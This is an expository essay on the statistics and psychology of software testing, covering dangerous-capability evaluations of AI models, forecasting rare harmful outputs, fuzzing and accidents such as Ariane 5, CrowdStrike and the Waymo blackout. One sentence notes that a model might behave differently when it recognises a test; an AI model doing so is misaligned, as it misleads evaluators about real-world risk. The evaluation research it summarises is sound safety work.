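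*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) describes a common misuse of the mathematics. A client wants approval for a safety-critical system and presents logs showing that its operating system ran for 100 million hours without failure. This is more than the rule requires for the client's target. But the result of each run can depend on every input the operating system has received since it started up, including the order and timing of those inputs. Hardly any such sequence will occur twice, so the client has no convincing way to show that future runs will be like the logged ones.

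They insist that future inputs must have exactly the same distribution as the recorded ones, and give an example of why a "very similar" distribution may not be enough. Some critical software has a maintenance mode, switched on by a special combination of inputs, in which it stops doing its normal job. Logs of ordinary operation won't contain that combination, but a new customer's equipment might occasionally send it. The program will then fail repeatedly for that customer, even though the logs show no failures.

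This demand is stricter than necessary. If a fraction d of real inputs come from situations that the testers left out, and the tests represent the rest correctly, the true failure rate can exceed the bound by at most d. But d is usually large compared with the failure rates people want to claim. After 10,000 prompts without a failure, the chatbot company has a bound of 0.03 percent. If 1 percent of its customers' prompts are in a language that nobody tested, the failure rate could still be slightly over 1 percent, more than thirty times the bound. Running more tests in the other languages would not reduce that 1 percent.

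Testers may also be wrong about what counts as an input. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a developer who assured assessors that his software didn't depend on satellite navigation signals and that he had tried to avoid such a dependency. When the assessors jammed the signals, the software soon stopped working as intended. The developer would not have found the dependency however many tests he ran with the signals available.

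The 3/n bound also holds only if the tester notices every failure. If her oracle catches only half of them, a clean run of n tests supports a bound of 6/n. To make this correction, she needs to know what fraction of failures the oracle catches.

### Driverless cars

Human drivers in the United States have roughly one fatal accident for every 100 million miles. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal accident to show with 95 percent confidence that they were no worse. In 2016 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, put the figure at 275 million miles, which would take about 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

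A large taxi service can collect miles much faster. If 3000 driverless taxis each covered 150 miles a day, they would reach 275 million miles in under two years. But they would be carrying passengers, so those miles would be evidence from use, not a test before release. The company would probably also update the software several times. Under Littlewood's cautious rule, each update would restart the count, though it seems excessive to discard all the earlier miles after a minor change. Minor crashes are more common, so the company can reach conclusions about them sooner, but fewer minor crashes don't guarantee fewer deaths.

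Some researchers want to reduce the amount of driving with sequential tests, in which the results so far determine when to stop. In Abraham Wald's version, the testers choose two failure rates, one unacceptable and the other comfortably low. After each test, they calculate how much more likely the results so far are under one rate than under the other, and they stop once this ratio is high or low enough.

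*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), a paper on assisted and automated driving, objects that the choice of the second, lower rate is arbitrary but has a large effect on the testing needed. Suppose the unacceptable rate is 1 in 1000 and the testers stop when the results are 20 times as likely under one rate as under the other. If the lower rate is 1 in 10,000, they can stop after about 3300 tests without a failure, but if it is 1 in 2000, they need about 6000.

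### Claims that an AI model can't do something dangerous

Wald's ratio also measures how much an AI company learns from a clean evaluation. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the example of 520 prompts that produce no harmful answers, and compares two possible harm rates for the model, 1 in 1000 and 1 in 2000. The clean result is 0.77 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the evaluation should now give the higher one a probability of about 44 percent, only slightly less than the original 50 percent. The same number of clean prompts would reveal even less about a rarer harm.

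*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, 2026) applies this kind of statistics to claims that a model can't do something, such as help with a cyberattack. An evaluator chooses a threshold success rate p₀ and gives the model n independent attempts, of which k succeed. The evaluator assumes that the true success rate is at least p₀, and rejects this assumption only if k would be surprisingly low at such a rate. When k is zero, this is the rule of three.

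The evaluator can also allow a few successes. Up to two in about 6300 attempts still support a rate below 1 in 1000 with 95 percent confidence. This takes more attempts than the test that requires 3000 attempts with no successes, but a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts would pass about 97 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for the shorter test. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's sequential version gives the same guarantees as a fixed test with up to 40 percent fewer attempts on average when the capability is absent.

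Companies usually test for several dangerous capabilities at once, which increases the chance of a mistake. Suppose a model succeeds at each of 20 dangerous tasks at exactly the threshold rate. If each task has its own test with a 5 percent error rate, and the tests are independent, the evaluator has a 64 percent chance of wrongly clearing the model on at least one task. The Bonferroni correction, one of two corrections the paper derives, divides the permitted error among the tasks. With 20 tasks, this raises the bound after a clean run from 3/n to about 6/n, so each task needs about twice as many attempts to reach the same bound.

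When Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published evaluations, they found that several widely cited ones included too few attempts to support the thresholds implied by their policy claims. More attempts would fix this, but they wouldn't show what a more skilled user could get the model to do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations can't establish an upper limit on a model's capabilities, because better tools, further training or a new way of using the model may let it succeed where it had failed. A thousand unsuccessful attempts with one set of tools are a sample only of what happens with those tools. The sample also wouldn't represent real use if the model behaved differently when it recognised a test.

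There are theoretical reasons to distinguish average performance from perfection. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) proves that evaluators can estimate a model's average error from random samples without knowing anything about how it works inside. If they need separate estimates for m groups of users with nothing in common, the number of tests grows in proportion to m. If the groups' requests overlap a lot, it can grow much more slowly.

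But the same paper proves that, in general, no practical number of tests from the outside can support the claim that a model handles every case in some large set correctly. Its proof uses a broad class of possible programs, some of which, like Kaner's chi-square program, make all their errors in a small region that the evaluator never tries. A real AI model may be easier to test than the worst program in the class, but the evaluator would need some knowledge of the model's structure to establish that.

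### Forecasting rare answers

An evaluator who sends each prompt once and marks the answer as good or bad loses information, because an AI model's answers to the same prompt vary. A prompt that the model refuses 999 times in 1000 will usually pass such a test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead estimate how likely each prompt is to produce the bad behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability. Most of them worked at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They wanted to use a few hundred prompts to predict the highest elicitation probability among many thousands.

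The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. It then plots the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare such high scores are. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events like the worst flood in a century, gives reasons to expect a roughly straight line. The method extends this line from the most dangerous queries in 1000 to forecast the most dangerous query in 100,000.

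They tested this on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, using another model to write 100,000 queries for each. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The straight-line forecast was within a factor of 10 of the true value 72 percent of the time. Its average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of about a factor of 250. It also underestimated the risk 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the straight line.

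These results mostly concern the probability of one exact harmful text, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out other wordings of the same instructions. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. In 75 percent of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. That is useful, but a company can hardly rely on it when a single harmful answer could be catastrophic.

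In their forecasts, Jones and colleagues also assume that queries after release come from the same distribution as those in the evaluation. They did not test what happens when the distributions differ, and they acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model. They also did not forecast for more than about 1000 times as many queries as they had sampled. They expect the line to extend to billions of queries, but did not have the resources to check.

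Sampling thousands of answers to every query takes a lot of compute. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found a way to estimate the probabilities with less. They first showed why testing one answer per request is misleading. They sent 313 harmful requests to five fairly small models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74 percent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent.

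To avoid sampling 10,000 answers each time, the researchers altered the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often. They sampled from this version and corrected for the difference in how likely each answer was. For example, if a harmful answer is 1000 times as likely from the unsafe version as from the original, it counts as one thousandth of a harmful answer. This technique, called importance sampling, matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

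Another model then reworded the requests without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 was about one in a million. For the most harmful of 25 rewordings, it was 19 percent. An evaluator who repeated the original request thousands of times would have learned very little about what happens when another user words it differently.

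Angell and colleagues also forecast the worst result among new queries with good accuracy, using 30 percent of the rewordings to predict the other 70 percent. But they split the rewordings at random, so most of the new queries were further versions of requests already in the evaluation. Predicting results for these is easier than predicting what happens when users ask for something the evaluators hadn't thought of. The method also needs access to the model's internal numbers, which companies rarely give to outsiders. It relies on a second AI model to judge the answers, and that model can make mistakes.

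## Experiments on what testers miss

A sample of tests can only represent the situations somebody thought to include. Since the 1960s, psychologists and computer scientists have run experiments that bear on how well people think of such situations, and most of the results are discouraging.

### Professionals testing short programs

Glenford Myers's 1979 book, which also describes the program with 100 trillion paths, opens with a testing exercise. A program reads three whole numbers, treats them as the sides of a triangle, and reports whether the triangle has three equal sides, two or none. Readers write down the inputs they would use to test it and score themselves against 14 questions. One question is whether they tried numbers like 1, 2 and 3, which form a flat line instead of a triangle because 1 + 2 = 3. Another is whether they tried such numbers in every order, since a programmer might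 only have checked that the first two sides add up to more than the third. According to Myers, experienced professional programmers scored 7.8 out of 14 on average.

This exercise measures what people plan to test, not how many bugs they find. Myers's *A controlled experiment in program testing and code walkthroughs/inspections* (1978) had already measured the number of bugs found. In it, 59 highly experienced professionals used seven methods to test a small PL/I program with 15 known errors. People who tested it alone found about five on average, whether or not they could read the code. Groups who read through the code together found about as many but used more working time. The best methods, counting both errors found and working time, used pairs who tested the program independently and then pooled their results.

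If two testers each find a third of the errors independently, together they should find 1 − (2/3)² = 5/9 of them, or about eight out of 15. If they both find the same five errors, the second tester adds nothing. Myers reported enormous differences between individuals, and some methods were better than others at finding certain types of error. Both kinds of variation make a second tester more likely to find errors the first missed.

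Later studies of inspections, in which several people read a design or code and then meet to list its defects, also suggest that people find most of the defects while working separately. Votta found that only about 5 percent of the defects in 50 industrial design inspections first came up at the meeting. Humphrey put the figure at about 25 percent.

People can also be wrong about which methods work for them. In a controlled study led by Victor Basili, code reading was more effective than two kinds of testing, but the participants believed the opposite.

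Myers's program was tiny, and his testers did not have modern tools, so the figure of one third doesn't transfer to a company today. The figure may also be too high, because Myers could only count the errors he knew about, and any he missed would lower the share.

### Lists with missing branches

To analyse how a system might fail, safety engineers often draw a fault tree, with the unwanted event at the top, its possible causes underneath, and the causes of those causes below that. If they forget a cause, they will underestimate the risk. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested whether people notice missing causes in a tree for a car that fails to start.

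The full tree had seven main branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems, vandalism and "all other problems". Participants estimated how many failures out of 100 belonged to each. Those who saw the full tree put 7.8 percent under "all other problems" and 39 percent under the starting system, the ignition and vandalism combined. Another group saw a tree without those three branches. This group should have put about 47 percent under "all other problems" but put only 14 percent there. They spread most of the failures from the missing branches over the branches they could still see, so the battery's share rose from 26 to 43 percent.

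Experienced mechanics did better, but when they saw a tree with three branches missing, they raised their estimate for "all other problems" by only about half as much as they should have. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still didn't adjust fully.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible explanations for this. People may judge how likely a cause is by how easily examples come to mind, and a missing branch doesn't bring any to mind (availability). They may be unsure where a problem belongs and assign it to a branch they can see (ambiguity). Or they may trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important (credibility). The study found that availability mattered most.

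Warning people about their biases may not help much. In *Judged frequency of lethal events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues asked students and members of the League of Women Voters how often people die of each of 41 causes. Participants' errors partly reflected how memorable or easy to imagine each cause was, and participants couldn't avoid these biases even when told to.

These participants were estimating frequencies, not testing software or searching for missing causes. Testers can search for missing causes, for example by reading old bug reports or watching customers. But the results suggest that a test plan can look complete to its reviewers even when it omits a whole category, such as slow network connections. This is one source of the imagination gap, the difference between the situations testers write down and those that occur in use.

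*Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits* (Strigini, 1996) applies this kind of psychology to the experts who decide whether software is safe enough. An expert who says a list of possible failures is complete is probably comparing it with lists he has seen before, so he will tend to miss unfamiliar kinds of omissions. Strigini argues that reliable intuition requires experience of many similar problems and some way of learning the correct answers. He warns that his sources favour the pessimistic side of a debate among psychologists about human judgment.

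*The Unconscious Art of Software Testing*, a Communications of the ACM column on the psychology of testing, is more optimistic about intuition. In its example, Myers's triangle program has handled 3, 4, 5 correctly, and a tester could next change the order of the numbers, the numbers themselves, or both. If she changes both and the program fails, she may struggle to find the cause, but making one small change at a time takes many more tests. According to the column, good testers have a "nose" for how fast to proceed, though they often can't explain it.

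The column offers no data, but its claim could be true even if Strigini is right about omissions. A tester learns within minutes that a test has found a bug, so she can develop a good sense of where bugs tend to be. But she may not learn about a bug she missed until a customer runs into it years later, and often she never finds out.

### Tests that confirm what the tester expects

In 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule he had in mind. They proposed other sets of three numbers, and he told them whether each one fitted. When they felt sure, they announced the rule. Many guessed something like "numbers that go up by two" and tried sets such as 8, 10, 12, which fitted. But the rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Only six students got it right without announcing a wrong rule first. Someone who believed the numbers had to go up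 by two could have learned more by trying 1, 2, 10, which breaks that rule but fits Wason's.

Software testers have a similar habit. Salman, Turhan and Vegas (2019) asked 42 graduate students to design tests from a written specification. The students wrote significantly more tests of behaviour the specification described than tests that went outside it. For the shop's quantity field, this would mean trying 5 and 500 more often than −1 or "abc". Some students worked under time pressure, but the researchers did not find that this made the tendency stronger. In earlier experiments, Leventhal, Teasley and colleagues (1994) found the same tendency, though it was weaker when testers were more expert or had a more thorough specification.

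It isn't clear how much harm this does. The psychologists Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued in 1987 that testing cases where one expects a "yes" is often a sensible strategy. Wason's students went wrong because their guesses were narrower than his rule, so every example that fitted a guess also fitted the rule. The shop's code has the opposite problem, because it accepts fewer quantities than it should. A tester who enters 1000 and expects the form to accept it will find the bug, even though her test is a confirming one. Customers mostly enter valid quantities, so a team that tested only nonsense inputs would miss many of the bugs that matter. Salman and colleagues counted types of tests, so their results don't show how many bugs a set with more disconfirming tests would have found.

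### Twenty-seven programs for the same job

If people overlook their own mistakes, a company could have several teams write the same program separately, run all the versions and use the output that most of them produce. This is called N-version programming. It works very well if the versions fail independently, meaning that one version's failure on an input doesn't make the others more likely to fail on it.

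John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in an experiment published in 1986. Students at two American universities worked from the same specification to write 27 versions of a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million inputs. Butler and Finelli report that the average failure rate was 0.0007 per input.

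If all 27 versions had failed independently at that average rate, at least two would have failed together on about 170 of the million inputs. Some versions were much more reliable than others, which lowers the expected number further. The actual number was 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight versions failed. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 percent confidence level.

The students did not have to copy from each other for this to happen. Some inputs are simply harder to handle correctly. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, several programmers had trouble with the same awkward geometry, such as the angle formed by three points on a straight line. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had described the general problem mathematically in 1985. Let θ be the share of all possible programmers whose version would fail on a particular input. If we pick an input and a programmer at random,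 the probability of failure is the average of θ, written E[θ]. If we pick two programmers separately, the probability that both versions fail is

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ),

where Var(θ), the variance, measures how much θ differs between inputs. Independence would give only the first term, so it holds only if every input is equally difficult.

Suppose one input in 1000 is hard and 70 percent of programmers get it wrong, while everyone handles the rest correctly. A single version then fails on 0.0007 of inputs, which matches the average in the experiment. Two versions fail together on 0.001 × 0.7² = 0.00049 of inputs, which is 1000 times the rate expected if failures were independent. A majority vote among three versions would fail slightly more often than a single version, because at least two of the three are wrong on 78 percent of hard inputs.

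Voting helps if the hard inputs are more common but fewer programmers get each one wrong. If seven inputs in 1000 are hard and 10 percent of programmers fail on each, a single version still fails on an average of 0.0007 of inputs. A vote among three versions fails on about 0.0002, but if the versions failed independently, it would fail on only about 0.0000015.

Knight and Leveson's programmers were students, and they wrote only one kind of program. Researchers have argued about the experiment's credibility, but Butler and Finelli cite other experiments that reached the same conclusion. They also explain why it is so tempting to assume that versions fail independently. Suppose three versions each fail once in a million runs, and the system runs them once per second and votes on their outputs. If the versions fail independently, the chance that the vote fails during an hour is about 1 in 100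 million. Without that assumption, it could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100.

Even a long test may not show whether versions fail independently. In another of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails about once in 100,000 hours, so independence would make joint failures extremely rare, on the order of one in 10 billion hours. If joint failures really happened once in 10 million hours, engineers could test the system for 100 years and still have about a 92 percent chance of never seeing one. They might then conclude that the versions were independent and claim a failure rate more than 300 times lower than the true one. By the rule of three, 100 years of testing without a joint failure only shows that such failures happen less than about once in 290,000 hours.

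Butler and Finelli conclude that such experiments can show that versions fail together too often, but can't show that they fail independently enough for use in aircraft. Experimenters learn about joint failures only by observing them, and a system whose versions fail together often enough to observe is already too unreliable for an aircraft.

### Inputs that nobody chose

One reply to these experiments is that a machine can test situations nobody has imagined. With a technique called fuzzing, a program can generate millions of inputs, including ones that no sensible person would write down.

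In 1988, Barton Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, was working over a telephone line during a storm. The storm added stray characters to what he typed, and he was surprised to see them crash common programs. This led him and his students to write a tool that produced random characters and fed them to almost 90 standard utilities on seven versions of Unix. Miller, Fredriksen and So report in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (1990) that they crashed more than 24 percent of the programs, including many that programmers used every day.

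Thirty years later, Miller, Zhang and Heymann (2020) repeated the study with much the same simple technique. On Linux, 9 of 74 utilities crashed or stopped responding, as did 12 of 76 on macOS and 15 of 78 on FreeBSD, another Unix-like system. These rates of 12 to 19 percent are lower than in 1990, but still high given that anyone could have used the method in the meantime.

Purely random inputs rarely get far into a program that expects a particular format. Suppose a program accepts a file only if its first four bytes match a fixed code, and checks them one at a time. Each byte has 256 possible values, so a random file has about a 1 in 4.3 billion (256⁴) chance of being accepted. Modern fuzzers therefore usually track which branches of the code each input reaches. When an input reaches a new branch, the fuzzer keeps it and makes further inputs by changing it slightly. If each change sets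 one of the four bytes, picked at random, to a random value, it has a 1 in 1024 chance of getting the next byte right, so the fuzzer needs about 4100 tries on average to match all four.

This works because the program checks one byte at a time. If it compared all four at once, a partly correct guess would reach no new branch, so the fuzzer would have no reason to keep it and improve on it. Many fuzzers can get past such comparisons, for example by copying the expected value out of the code.

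A basic fuzzer also has a crude oracle. It detects crashes and hangs, but it would miss a bug that made the shop's form charge every customer twice. The researchers who found more than 325 compiler bugs solved this problem by comparing the output of several compilers, but most programs don't have ten alternatives that should produce identical output.

Property-based testing provides a better oracle. Koen Claessen and John Hughes introduced the best-known early tool, QuickCheck, in 2000. The programmer writes a property that should hold for every input, rather than individual test cases. An example is "if the shop saves an order and loads it again, nothing has changed". She also writes or chooses a generator, which is code that produces random orders. The tool then tries the property on, say, 100 of them. If one fails, the tool "shrinks" it by repeatedly removing items or reducing numbers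 while the failure persists. The programmer might then see an order for one item with an accent in the customer's name, rather than one for 37 items with an accent somewhere in it.

But people still choose the properties and the generators. Suppose the shop's programmer writes the property that the quantity field should accept every whole number from 1 to 1000, and her generator picks these numbers with equal probability. If the field wrongly rejects only 1000, 100 random tests have less than a 10 percent chance of finding the bug. A person who knows to try the edges would find it immediately, which is why many generators favour edge values. And if it never occurs to her that a customer might not have a street address, her generator will probably give every customer one, however many orders it produces.

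### Language models as testers

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can read code and guess where a mistake might be, which ordinary fuzzers can't do. In March 2026, Anthropic and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reported that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 security bugs in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla's own engineers checked the reports, fixed the bugs and rated 14 of them as high severity. Mozilla had fuzzed Firefox for years, but said the model also found types of logic errors that its fuzzers had missed.

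In April 2026, Anthropic reported that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found a 16-year-old bug in FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing library. Automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without exposing the bug, another example of the weakness of line coverage. According to Anthropic, the maintainers have fixed it. But more than 99 percent of the vulnerabilities the model had found were still unfixed at the time, so Anthropic withheld the details and outsiders could not check most of its claims.

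These reports show that language models can find bugs that years of other testing had missed, but not what share of the bugs they find, because nobody knows how many there are. Myers needed a list of the errors to work out that his testers had found a third of them.

False reports are also a serious burden on developers. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a program for transferring data, ended the project's payments for security reports in January 2026. He wrote that since the start of 2025, fewer than one report in 20 had turned out to be a real vulnerability, and he put much of the blame on people submitting plausible nonsense from AI models. Yet curl's developers fixed dozens of bugs that more careful researchers had found with AI tools. The value of AI-assisted reports seems to depend heavily on whether somebody checks them before sending them.

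Models can also supply the properties for property-based testing. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz and colleagues (2025) had an AI agent read the code and documentation of 100 popular Python packages, propose properties, test them and report any failures. The researchers reviewed a sample of the reports by hand and judged that 56 percent described real bugs, and that 32 percent described real bugs worth reporting to the maintainers. Of the 21 reports that scored highest on a ranking they developed, 86 percent described real bugs. These were the researchers' own judgments, but maintainers accepted three of the patches they submitted.

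Companies increasingly have models write both the code and its tests, so the tests may miss the same things as the code. Suppose a model sees the shop's faulty check and writes a test for it. It may assume the code does what the shop wants, and write a test that expects the form to reject 1000. The test would then pass until somebody fixed the bug.

Huang and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in 11 language models in *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*. On examples from real software projects, the tests that models wrote from incorrect code were 47 percent worse at detecting bugs than the tests they wrote from correct code. Giving the models a description of the intended behaviour in ordinary language improved bug detection by 34 percent. This is roughly as expected, since a tester can't learn from the code alone what its author meant to write.

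A company might instead have one model write the code and a different one test it, much as Myers had his pairs work separately. But different models may also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared how more than 350 models answered standard test questions and did some other tasks. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Picking at random among three wrong options would have led them to agree a third of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. The models did not write tests in this experiment, so the overlap in what they miss when they test code could be larger or smaller.

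## Accident reports on situations left out of the tests

Laboratory experiments show that people overlook situations, but accident reports are better evidence of how an experienced team comes to leave one out of the tests for a real product, because investigators often establish which tests the team ran and why. Sometimes nobody thought of the situation. In other cases, the team had made an assumption that ruled it out, or people knew it could happen but considered it too rare to prepare for.

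### Callers who hung up while on hold

In his 1997 column, Kaner describes a bug he helped create as a programmer on the same office telephone system that crashed because of missing code. He warns that he has simplified the story and probably misremembered some details.

Each phone had its own processor and display, and its user could have up to ten calls on hold. The phone kept information about these calls on a stack, a list in memory where a program adds and removes entries. Ten places should have been enough, but the programmers provided 20 in case the program sometimes failed to remove a call. They wanted to check the stack whenever a call changed state, but this took too long, and people expect a dial tone as soon as they pick up a phone. Instead, the phone emptied the stack whenever it was idle, with no calls connected, waiting or on hold.

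The programmers drew a diagram of the states a phone could be in, such as ringing or connected, and the events that moved it from one to another. The diagram showed a user hanging up on a caller who was on hold, but not the caller hanging up, so nobody wrote the code to remove her entry from the stack when she did. Her call still disappeared from the display, and the system still freed her line.

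The leftover entries did no harm until they filled too much of the stack, which had 20 places. After ten callers had hung up, there was still room for ten calls on hold. After eleven had hung up, a tenth call on hold overflowed the stack, so the phone transferred its calls to up to two backup phones and rebooted. If the people using those phones were just as busy, more callers gave up, the backup phones crashed too, and the calls went back to the first phone. This happened to stockbrokers who were trying out the system before its general release.

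A tester who put one caller on hold and then had her hang up would have seen nothing wrong. With no other calls in progress, the phone became idle and emptied its stack a few instructions later, so the stack would probably have looked correct even in a debugger. To crash the phone, the tester would have needed eleven callers to hang up while on hold and then ten more calls on hold, without the phone becoming idle at any point. Nobody designed such a test; the team had fixed its known stack problems about a year earlier and had no reason to expect more.

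Easier tests would also have found the bug. A tester could have kept a second call connected, so that the phone never became idle, and checked the stack after a single caller hung up. Or she could have reduced the stack to ten places for the test, so that one leftover entry and ten calls on hold would have crashed the phone. The extra ten places made the bug less harmful to customers but harder for testers to find.

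Some emergency call centres were also interested in trying the system. Their dispatchers put less urgent callers on hold, so their phones would often have had full queues. Kaner thinks the crashes would probably have caused deaths. His company was reluctant to send the centres buggy code and never did.

### A rocket tested without its trajectory

On 4 June 1996, Europe's Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to the conversion of a single number.

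The rocket had two identical devices for measuring its orientation and movement, one active and one as a backup. Their software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. One part of it aligned the device before launch and calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity. The software converted this number from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit whole number, which can't be larger than 32,767. About 30 seconds after lift-off, the number exceeded that limit. The backup device shut down, and the active one shut down about a twentieth of a second later for the same reason. The main computer then treated the active device's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't occurred.

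The alignment function served no purpose after lift-off. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that, if something interrupted the countdown at the last moment, the launch team could restart without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. The feature had been useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need it. The board presumed that engineers kept it because they thought it unwise to change software that worked well.

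The engineers had analysed every operation that could cause this type of error, found seven variables at risk and protected four. They didn't protect all seven because they had a target of using at most 80 percent of the computer's capacity. They left the other three unprotected because they believed that these were physically limited or had a large safety margin. One of the three was horizontal velocity. The engineers' belief was correct for Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast. The board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check the unprotected variables. The project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the device's specification.

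The device's supplier could have caught the error on the ground by putting the device on a turntable and feeding it simulated acceleration signals from an Ariane 5 flight. The supplier tested the device rigorously in other ways, but the specification didn't mention Ariane 5's trajectory, so the supplier had no trajectory requirement to test against.

The simulations of the complete flight gave the project a second chance to find the fault. The project originally planned to include the real devices, but in 1992 it decided to use software models of them instead. It argued, among other things, that the devices had already passed their own tests and that the simulated signals wouldn't be precise enough. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board accepted these arguments as technically valid, but said such a test should also check whether the whole system works for its particular purpose. The models supplied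 measurements without running the faulty code, so they could not fail as the real devices did. After the accident, engineers ran the device's software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure.

The software looked reliable because it had worked on Ariane 4, but those flights had tested it under different conditions from Ariane 5's. The backup didn't help because it ran the same software and so had the same bug. The designers had planned for random hardware faults, which rarely affect two devices at once.

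### The missing twenty-first input

On 19 July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains what went wrong.

CrowdStrike's program, Falcon, looks for signs of attack on a computer. Part of it runs in the Windows kernel, so a serious error there crashes the whole machine. The company often sends out new detection rules, which are data rather than code, so that it can respond to new attacks without replacing the program. In February 2024, CrowdStrike introduced a new type of rule for attacks that abuse the channels through which Windows programs communicate. Its definition listed 21 inputs, but Falcon's code supplied only 20.

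A rule can require a particular pattern in an input, or it can use a wildcard, which accepts anything. If the 21st field contained a wildcard, Falcon didn't read the missing input. CrowdStrike's developers had selected 12 automated test cases to represent expected use, and every rule in them had a wildcard in that field. The first rules sent to customers did too, so several releases caused no problems. On 19 July, one of two new rules required a specific pattern in the 21st field, so Falcon tried to read an input beyond the end of the list, and Windows crashed.

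CrowdStrike also had a program that checked new rules against the definition before release. The definition wrongly listed 21 inputs. The program approved a rule that used all 21 because the rule and the check both relied on that wrong number.

One test with a specific pattern in the 21st field would have revealed the mismatch. The developers could have written it without predicting the attacks of July, by trying a specific pattern in each field they had defined. But they chose their test data by hand and concentrated on whether rules detected attacks correctly. Installing the new rules on a few Windows test computers before release would very likely have caught the problem too. CrowdStrike hadn't required this for each new rule because it had already tested the rule type with an earlier example.

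Falcon had also passed Microsoft's certification, which CrowdStrike says included stress tests, fuzzing and deliberately injected faults. Those tests used the rules that existed at the time. CrowdStrike now tests every field with a specific pattern, tests every new rule and checks the length of the list before reading from it. It also releases rules in stages, which limits the damage when a test misses something.

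### Dark traffic lights across a third of a city

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut the power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the city, had designed its cars to treat an intersection with dark lights as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. If a car is unsure, it sends a remote operator a request to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these requests as a precaution early in its service, and they had worked in smaller outages.

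Waymo (2026) told California's transport regulator that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some time between noon and 11 p.m. For the first few hours, the cars had no notable trouble with the dark traffic lights. At about 5 p.m., the number of requests to operators rose well above normal, the operators took longer to answer, and some cars stood at intersections while they waited. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

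The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that day, and more than 96 percent of these ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) mistakes the number of stops for the number of cars when it describes more than 1,500 confused robotaxis.

A queue of requests to remote operators can grow suddenly even if each car behaves as intended. KQED reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country. As an invented example, suppose each operator can answer two requests a minute, so that together they can answer 140. If 100 cars each send a request every five minutes, 20 requests arrive per minute and hardly any car waits. If 800 cars do the same, 160 arrive per minute, and the queue at first grows by 20 every minute. It eventually stops growing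 because waiting cars send no new requests, but by then many cars are standing in traffic. A test with one car at one dark traffic light would not reveal this problem.

Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some of the stalled cars were also blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving certain cars first, which is hard if remote operators handle each car separately.

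SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists consequences for emergency services, including an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late and a fire crew whose route to a burning building was blocked. Firefighters at the substation had to move a Waymo car to make room for other units. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. The agency admits that it can't always separate the effects of the stalled cars from those of the power cut.

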